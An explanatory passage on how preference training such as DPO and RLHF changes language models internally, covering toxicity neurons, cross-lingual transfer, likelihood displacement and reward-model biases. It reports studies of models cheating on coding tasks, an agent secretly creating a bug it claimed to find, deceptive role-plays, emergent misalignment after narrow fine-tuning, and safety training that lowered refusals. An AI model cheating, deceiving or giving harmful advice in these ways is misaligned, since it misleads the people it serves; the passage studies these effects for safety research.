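where x is the prompt and y is the response. Solving for r gives β log(π\*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when people compare two responses to the same prompt, so the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives each response an implicit reward (the formula leaves out x, since the prompt is the same throughout):

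$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The fraction compares the response's probability now with its probability in the frozen copy. DPO puts the implicit rewards into the formula for preferences and minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

The loss is close to zero when the preferred response $y_w$ has a much higher implicit reward than the rejected response $y_l$, and it grows as the reward of $y_l$ rises above that of $y_w$.

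Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)$$

Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and training can change their scores directly. Let β and the step size both be 1. At the start, the model is identical to its copy, so every fraction is 1 and every implicit reward is 0. The loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.69, and the strength of the update is σ(0) = 0.5.

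| | Polite (preferred) | Rude (rejected) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Change in score | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Probability after | 32.6% | 18.0% | 49.4% |

The implicit rewards are now log(32.6/20) = 0.49 and log(18.0/30) = −0.51. Their difference is 1, so the loss falls to 0.31. The next update has a strength of only σ(−1) = 0.27.

In a real model, responses share weights, so training on one response can also change the probabilities of others. The loss can even fall while the preferred and rejected responses both become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability drops by a larger factor. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

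### Removing a concept or avoiding it

The DPO loss depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it leaves open which internal change should produce them. Suppose that a neuron has an activity of 2, and that its value vector (the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream) has a dot product of 1.5 with the unembedding vector of a swear word. The neuron then adds 3 to the word's score. Training could reduce this to 1 in several ways:

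- It could change the value vector so that the dot product is 0.5. This removes most of the stored association.
- It could change earlier layers so that the neuron's activity falls to 0.67. The association stays in the weights, but the model uses it less on this prompt.
- It could make other neurons subtract 2, which creates a counterweight.

All of these changes give the same output on this prompt, but they differ on a new prompt that strongly activates the neuron by another route. After the first change, the neuron adds little to the output, but after the second it can promote the swear word as strongly as before.

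### Toxic vectors that survived in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for these changes in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments, labelled as toxic or not, and searched for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the probe's direction. Several of these vectors promoted swear words, and one promoted "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2's text from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

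The DPO training data consisted of generated pairs of continuations for sentences from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's normal output, and the rejected one was output pushed towards toxicity with the probe. Training lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. All of them, including the token embeddings and the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. But the toxic neurons were less active because their input vectors matched their keys less closely.

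This shift came from many tiny changes in earlier layers, where most of the value vectors had moved in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's activation function, which gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative output instead of zero. If 1,000 inactive neurons each have an output of −0.1, and training moves each of their value vectors by −0.01 along some direction, the residual stream moves by 1,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.01) = +1 along that direction.

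Lee and colleagues then reversed DPO's effect by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. They concluded that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

The reversal confirms that these value vectors still promote toxic words. It is weaker evidence about how DPO reduced toxicity, because a tenfold increase can make the neurons far more active than they were in the original model. DPO's smaller reduction in the same neurons' activity might explain only part of the drop in toxicity.

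### Four groups of neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each original model, they identified the 256 neurons whose value vectors best matched a toxicity probe and set each neuron's activity to its average in the DPO-tuned model. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, this patch should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity.

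| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, about 3% in Llama, and about 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small changes across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons contributed less to the toxicity direction after DPO, while the others contributed more.

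Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups. A neuron's contribution is its activity multiplied by the alignment of its value vector with the toxicity direction, and either number can be negative. The table includes an invented example for each group, with an alignment of 0.5 or −0.5.

| Value vector points | Activity in the example | Contribution to toxicity | Share in Llama | Share in GPT-2 |
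|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 25.4% | 6.9% |
| towards toxicity | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 | 24.4% | 39.1% |
| away from toxicity | 0.40 → 0.50 | −0.20 → −0.25 | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| away from toxicity | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 25.5% | 50.9% |

In the example, the four contributions add up to 0 before training and −0.12 after. Only the first group fits the earlier account, in which DPO makes active toxic neurons less active. The last two groups make the text less toxic by becoming more active. Some of their value vectors point in roughly the opposite direction to vectors that promote swear words.

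Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and more in GPT-2 and Mistral. This is good evidence that the effect is spread across neurons, but not that there are four separate mechanisms. Two signs can combine in only four ways, so every neuron that contributed less to toxicity after DPO must fall into one of the groups. The patch leaves out the neurons that moved towards toxicity, which probably explains why it can lower toxicity more than DPO. It also lowered a measure of how well the models continue Wikipedia sentences, while DPO barely changed that measure.

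The newer study confirms the other half of Lee and colleagues' account. After DPO, the value vectors again had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals, so DPO mostly changed how active the neurons were rather than what they add. Yang and colleagues infer that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might bring toxic text back. That would follow if the safe behaviour depends on a fine balance, but they did not test random disturbances.

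Both studies cover one narrow behaviour that the models had already learned during pre-training, so they cannot show whether preference training creates new concepts in a model.

### How many weights change, and by how much

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that changed during fine-tuning in publicly released models. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Other preference and reinforcement learning methods left at least 68.5% unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

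Nearly all weight matrices had a similar share of changed weights, except the normalisation weights, which hardly changed. Repeating the DPO training with all but the changed weights frozen produced almost the same model. 94% of its weights were equal to those from full training, and it did slightly better on the test questions.

Preferences themselves are probably not the reason why so few weights change. What matters more is whether the training text resembles what the model would already write:

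| Share of weights unchanged | Text close to the model's own | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81% | about 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 91% | about 7% |

The figures come from different models, so only the large differences mean much. DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning on similar data, so DPO belongs in the left column.

The share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. With a much stricter limit, the unchanged share for the 70-billion-parameter model falls from 95.2% to 87.6%. The models also store weights to only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change.

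Sparse updates are common after preference training, but not universal. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that about 98% of the weights changed in variants of Qwen3-14B, whether the training was supervised or used rewards. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that supervised and reinforcement learning have essentially the same effect on the structure of the weights.

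There is more agreement that the changes are small. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared base and post-trained models in eight configurations. Almost every weight matrix changed, but each layer as a whole kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original. The average change ranged from 0.6% of the size of the original weights in a Mistral model to 11–16% in Llama 3.2 models. The study links the larger changes to heavier use of RLHF, but the models also differ in other ways.

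Cosine similarity can understate the importance of such changes. Adding a change about a seventh as long as the original vector can still leave a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the old and new vectors. As the GPT-2 results show, much smaller changes can alter behaviour if thousands of them act in the same direction.

### Reactions that appear before the response

Fine-tuning can change which concepts a model activates on a given text, even if it barely changes the weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the J-lens to compare a finished Claude model with its base model.

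In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the J-lens gave "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the finished model. When the dose was a normal 1,000 mg, the J-lens gave "safely" and "safe". In the base model, it gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The finished model represented the overdose as dangerous while still processing the user's message.

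The researchers repeated the comparison with nine prompts that mention a bereavement, ten that describe a hazard, and seven that ask the model to think of an answer without revealing it. The base and finished models gave similar responses, and words such as "sorry" or "danger" were prominent in both as they responded. In the finished model, these words usually also reached the top of the J-lens while it was processing the user's message. So the base model already had the concepts, and post-training changed when they became active.

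One likely reason is that a base model has to predict the user's next word, while a finished model only has to prepare its own response and can use the vectors at the user's words to do so.

The finished model's J-space also contained comments on its own behaviour. When it played a character other than Claude, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high at the start of its turn, which never happened in the base model. In another test, the researchers began the model's answer with an option it had earlier rejected. "BUT" then appeared in the J-lens, much more strongly than in the base model. The model still argued for that option in 88% of cases, so the objection had little visible effect on what it wrote.

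These comparisons cover all of Claude's post-training, so they cannot isolate the effect of preference data. Another experiment in the same paper examined some of the stages separately, using a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. It counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the J-lens as the model began to answer 40 ordinary coding requests. The words were almost absent in a normal model. They appeared after fine-tuning on documents that described ways of cheating, and became more common after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. RLHF safety training then made them less common but did not eliminate them.

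### What the five views predict

If token embeddings store word meanings and preference training changes those meanings, the embeddings should change too. In GPT-2 they barely did. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found that the main directions of the unembedding matrix, which Gemma also uses for its token embeddings, were virtually the same in Gemma 2 2B before and after instruction tuning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several directions changed from brackets and punctuation to words in Turkish, Korean and English, but directions for offensive vocabulary remained in that model too. These results are compatible with the view that embeddings store word meanings, since training could change which words a model uses without changing the meanings it stores.

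If layers build meaning in context, the same tokens should produce different vectors after training, as they do in the Tylenol example. The example is also consistent with the finding that updates are spread over all layers, but it does not show that the layers learned a new concept.

If concepts are directions, training should mostly move vectors along existing directions. Yang and colleagues' results partly support this. Subtracting the probe direction in the last layer achieved between half and nearly all of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. They also built a toxicity direction by subtracting the average token embedding of five friendly words from that of five swear words. They used it to decide which neurons to adjust and which way, and this lowered toxicity without any training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes similar evidence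 from another experiment, in which DPO raised a model's internal estimate of success for rewarded behaviours along an existing direction.

The weight updates look less simple, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that they used more than 99% of the possible dimensions, though that figure counts dimensions with even a tiny change. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* also cites a finding that a single dimension of the update preserved most of the gain from reinforcement learning with checkable answers. That finding does not show whether the same is true of preference training.

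Research on preference-based fine-tuning has hardly tested the view that concepts are curved shapes, since both toxicity studies reduced toxicity to one direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, many value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another. Toxicity may therefore take several dimensions to represent, but this result isn't evidence that it is curved.

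The effect of DPO is explained much better by many neurons each contributing a little than by the idea that DPO switches off a few neurons that hold the concept of toxicity, which is not the main way DPO works. The many-neuron account also explains why the knowledge of toxicity survives. A neuron's value vector determines what the neuron contributes, and DPO left those vectors almost unchanged.

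## Why the effects of preference training spread to new cases

A preference dataset covers only a tiny share of the prompts a model will receive, so developers rely on training to change its behaviour on the rest too. This can work because every prompt passes through the same weights. When two texts produce similar vectors or activate the same neurons, an update that changes the model's response to one usually changes its response to the other. But the model's representations determine which texts count as similar, and they may group texts differently than the people who chose the data expected.

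### English data, less toxic text in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, used DPO to train multilingual models on the 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations from Lee and colleagues' study of GPT-2. They then tested the models in 17 languages with prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, generating 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages.

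| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models probably improved less because the researchers trained less than 2% of their parameters, whereas they trained all the parameters of mGPT and the smaller BLOOM. All six models wrote somewhat less fluent text after training, as measured with another language model.

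Li and colleagues attribute this spread to neurons whose keys respond to toxic prompts in many languages and whose value vectors promote related words in many languages. They searched mGPT with an English toxicity probe, as Lee and colleagues had done in GPT-2. Of the 100 value vectors closest to the probe, Li and colleagues kept the 36 whose neurons were active after English prompts. One of these vectors promotes "propaganda", "corrupt" and "fraud", along with related words in German and Russian.

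Lowering the activity of these 36 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO also made them less active in all 17 languages. These results show that a few shared neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO works mainly through them. The researchers chose how much to lower the activity. When Yang and colleagues instead set neurons in other models to their activity levels after DPO, the most toxic neurons accounted for only a small part of DPO's effect. The many small changes DPO makes to the activity of other neurons may also carry over to other languages, which would explain the transfer equally well.

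If the transfer depends on shared representations, it should be strongest for languages that the model represents similarly to English. Li and colleagues tested this with 200 toxic English prompts and their translations. For each translation, they checked whether the English prompt with the most similar vector was the original. Languages with more correct matches tended to show larger drops in toxicity after English-only DPO (r = 0.73).

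Romance and Germanic languages did best on both measures. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's training data. With only 17 languages, it is hard to separate the effect of having little training text from the effect of being unlike English. Either way, the prediction is useful because developers can make it before any preference training.

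### Languages that the training does not reach

Training against toxic continuations seems to carry over to other languages better than some other safety training does. Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite found that training a model in English to refuse harmful requests carried over poorly to other languages, including Chinese. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an estimate that RLHF reduces harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of training text but only 20% in languages with little.

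Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the cause inside the models. They averaged a model's vectors at the end of harmful English prompts, and subtracted the average for safe ones. This gives a direction r_en, which they call the refusal direction. They computed the same difference, r_ℓ, for prompts in another language, and measured how much of the English direction it retains:

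$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

For example, if r_en = (10, 0) and r_ℓ = (1, 6), the retained share is 10%. The model still separates harmful from safe prompts in the other language, but mostly along a direction that English safety training may not have connected to refusals.

The researchers tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In layer 16, the retained share was 27% for Swahili in Llama but below 10% for the other 11 language-model pairs, and negative for several of them. Rewriting the prompts to fit local culture changed these shares little.

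Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models represent the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. Their evidence that the models represent these concepts is that the literal and localised versions of the prompts produce very similar vectors. But a model that understands little of either version could also produce very similar vectors. The study compared vectors, not responses, so it does not show how often the models comply with harmful requests in these languages.

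Some researchers design the training objective to produce this transfer. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a method that uses the gap in reward between safe and unsafe responses across languages, so it does not need preference pairs in each language. The review also describes an attempt to train a model to refuse by imitating another model. This made jailbreaks succeed up to 16.6 percentage points more often because the model had learned from ambiguous refusals.

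### Preferring "No" to "Never" can promote "Yes"

Shared representations can also spread effects that nobody wants. DPO increases the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. For single tokens such as "No" and "Never", this gap is the dot product of the final vector h with the difference between their rows in the unembedding matrix, as it was for "queen" and "king". A DPO step therefore moves h along that difference, which changes the score of every token z in the vocabulary:

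$$\Delta\,\text{score}(z) = \eta\; w_z \cdot (w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Never}})$$

where w_z is the row for token z and η is the size of the step.

Suppose the embeddings of "No", "Never" and "Yes" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 2). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 1), so a step of size 1 in that direction raises the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by 1, 0 and 2. The table shows what happens under the DPO loss with β = 1 if the model starts by favouring "No".

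| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.69 |
| Change in score | +1 | 0 | +2 | |
| Probability after | 41% | 3% | 56% | 0.31 |

This step succeeds by DPO's measure, since it raises the odds of "No" against "Never" from 6 to about 16. But it also makes "No" less likely, and "Yes" is now the most likely answer. The first number separates both negative words from "Yes", but the subtraction cancels it because "No" and "Never" share it. That leaves only the second number, which is larger for "Yes" than for "No".

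After a small step, a token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the average rise across all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Here that average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2. The score for "No" rises by only 1, so "No" becomes less likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived this explanation of likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and tested it on real models. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt asking whether it agrees with a statement. They did this with ten randomly chosen prompts for each model, and the table gives the average of the largest drop in each run.

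| Model | Training preferred | Probability of the preferred token | Other tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | "yes", "Yes" after a space |

In the last row, the displacement is harmless because the probability went to other tokens for the same word. In the other rows, part of the probability went to words that contradict the preferred answer. Researchers had previously attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long responses or large numbers of examples, but it can occur without any of them.

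### Two refusals that teach a model to comply

In a longer response, the model predicts each token from a different final vector. Training also changes the unembedding matrix, so lowering a token's score in one context lowers it in other contexts with similar final vectors. If the preferred and rejected responses produce similar vectors, making the rejected response less likely can also make the preferred one less likely.

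Razin and colleagues measure this risk with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S⁺ be the sum of the final vectors from which the model predicts the preferred response, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = S^+ \cdot S^- - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

Suppose the preferred response is a refusal with S⁺ = (3, 1). If the rejected response is a slightly different refusal with S⁻ = (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If the rejected response is a harmful answer with S⁻ = (−1, 3), the score is 0 − 10 = −10. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response.

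The formula is an approximation. The theorem behind it assumes that training can change each final vector freely, and it gives every pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. The researchers found that most of these coefficients were positive in real models, and set them all to 1.

The approximation still worked well. The researchers chose groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public set of preference data, with CHES scores ranging from low to high, and trained models on each group separately. Training on the groups with low scores raised the probability of the preferred responses, while training on groups with higher scores lowered it, by more as the scores increased. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their last vectors predicted these changes.

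The most serious example came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had a model write two responses to each unsafe prompt and marked refusals as better than other responses. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs was meant only to increase refusals, but it lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The rates also fell on prompts outside the training data.

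Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusals. Without the adjustment, pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. This remedy discards most of the data, which may be too much when the aim is general helpfulness rather than one narrow behaviour.

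Adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found that it largely stopped preferred responses from becoming less likely, but did not test whether they would have become less likely without it.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the difficult pairs. They apply DPO when raters scored the two responses far apart, and train the model to imitate the preferred response when the scores were close. This did better than DPO alone on tests of general chat. However, they sort pairs by rating, and responses with similar ratings can have very different content, so their method may not catch the pairs with high CHES scores.

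Another approach changes the penalty for moving away from the original model. If t is a response's probability divided by its original probability, ordinary DPO corresponds to the function t log t, which is lowest at t ≈ 0.37. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) argues that this makes probabilities more likely to fall, and proposes a function that is lowest at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged.

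### Rewards that depend on words or on vectors

The effects of RLHF and DPO may also spread differently, because their rewards come from different parts of a model. RLHF uses an explicit reward model, which takes the dot product of a learned vector u and the vector h that a language model produces after processing a prompt and response. DPO uses an implicit reward, which depends on the probabilities of the response's tokens.

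Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, calculated how one training step changes the reward of a new response. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that the vectors h stay fixed. The explicit reward of a response with vector h_new then changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\; h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$$

where h⁺ and h⁻ belong to the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose "I agree" has the vector (2, 1) and "I disagree" has (−2, 1). Their difference is (4, 0), so a response such as "That's right", with the vector (1.5, 0), gains 6η although it has no words in common with "I agree".

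With an implicit reward, training on "Yes" over "No" changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No" in the unembedding matrix, so the model learns nothing about whether "Sure" is better than "Nope". Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token responses and fixed vectors, an implicit reward model stays at chance on words that were not in its training data.

In the example with "No" and "Never", the final vector moved and the unembedding matrix stayed fixed, so training on two words also affected a third. Real training changes both, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is stronger. The researchers therefore trained all the weights of four small models to prefer sentences that agree with a statement over sentences that disagree. Both kinds of reward model ranked all the original sentences correctly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every sentence correctly, while the implicit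 ones got only about 2% right. Guessing would get 50% right, so training had made the implicit models favor the wrong paraphrase.

A larger test with six models gave a more mixed picture:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | new chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
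| Maths | new examples from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | another set of maths problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models generalised better to new wording of similar content, while implicit models generalised better from chat to maths and code.

Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit models must learn to write good responses in order to recognise them, which some researchers had suggested as the reason these models do worse. They used a graph puzzle whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. An implicit model recognised solutions for new graphs with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce any.

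The weak results on translated responses seem to conflict with the success of English-only DPO in 17 languages, possibly because ranking two chat responses depends on many details of wording, while toxicity depends more on representations that languages share. Razin and colleagues also scored how well a model ranks existing responses, while Li and colleagues scored the text a model writes. A model that ranks responses well won't necessarily write good ones, so the ranking results are only indirect evidence about whether RLHF or DPO produces the better model.

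### Values that reward models inherit from pre-training

An explicit reward model generalises through the vectors of the language model it was built from, so it may also inherit preferences that are not in its own training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested for such preferences in ten leading reward models built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

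In earlier work with the same method, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The new study found a broader pattern, with Llama-based models giving relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was medium-sized, and it reversed when the question was about the worst thing.

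Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words before any instruction tuning. To test whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of both, using identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With a second dataset, the gap became small only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both the Gemma and Llama models after that many comparisons.

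Preference data can therefore weaken an inherited bias, but the amount needed depends on the starting models and probably on the value in question. The study measured reward models' scores for one-word answers only and did not use those models to train language models, so it is still unclear how much of the bias would reach a chatbot's ordinary responses.

### Similar effects in supervised training

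Shared representations also spread the effects of other kinds of training. Two well-studied examples are counterfactual reflection training and emergent misalignment. Neither is mainly preference training, so they are evidence about fine-tuning in general.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces counterfactual reflection training as a test of whether a model reasons with the concepts it is ready to talk about. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during 10,000 tasks to ask a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained the model to write the same reflections without the principles. This was supervised training on the reflections alone, with no examples of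 better behaviour in the tasks.

The model nevertheless became more honest even when nobody asked it to reflect. In one test, it had to report on a software task in which an agent claimed to have found a bug that the agent had secretly created. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. In role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive users, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

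After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the J-lens before the model responded. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score back to 0.22 but did not change the untrained model's score. This is good evidence that the training reduced dishonesty through these concepts. The evidence from role-plays is weaker, because removing such vectors raised the trained model's deception score only to 0.23 and also made the untrained model more deceptive.

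Emergent misalignment is a harmful version of the same spread. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, so it does not require imitating examples.

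The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning. The feature with the strongest control over the misbehaviour responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters during pre-training. Because these characters also give bad advice, strengthening the feature helps the model fit the new data, but it also makes the model behave like them in other ways.

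In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and linked them to web documents about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct needs such a representation to become misaligned. Nadaf had the model process identical answers after a description of the speaker as reckless or cautious, and used the differences between the resulting vectors to find a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the result does not show that the misalignment can be separated from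 that behaviour.

### What can be predicted in advance

Researchers can predict some of these effects from a model's vectors before training it further. Sentence retrieval ranks languages by how much they are likely to benefit from English data, and CHES scores rank preference pairs by how likely training on them is to backfire. In token embeddings, the angle between two semantic scales similarly predicted how much a change along one would affect the other.

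Nadaf took questions unrelated to the training data, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and calculated how far the first step of fine-tuning would shift the model towards the misaligned answer. These calculated shifts predicted the model's shifts up to 375 steps later, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, but mostly because they reflected how easily the model's preference on each question moves under any training. They were much less useful for distinguishing harmful from harmless data. Insecure code had a slightly larger effect at the first step than the same code presented as teaching material, but ordinary chat data had a larger effect than either.

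Monitoring a feature during training can give an early warning of misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the usual tests still found no misaligned answers. They first identified this feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. But it also ranked among the top 100 of 2.1 million features when they sorted them by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning data alone, so a developer who did not know what to look for might have found it.

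It is much harder to predict which responses will become more likely. For one-token answers, a developer can compare every row of the unembedding matrix with the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens, and "Yes" would stand out before training begins. There are far too many longer responses to check them all. A developer can test for specific outcomes, such as compliance with unsafe requests, but only those someone has thought of.
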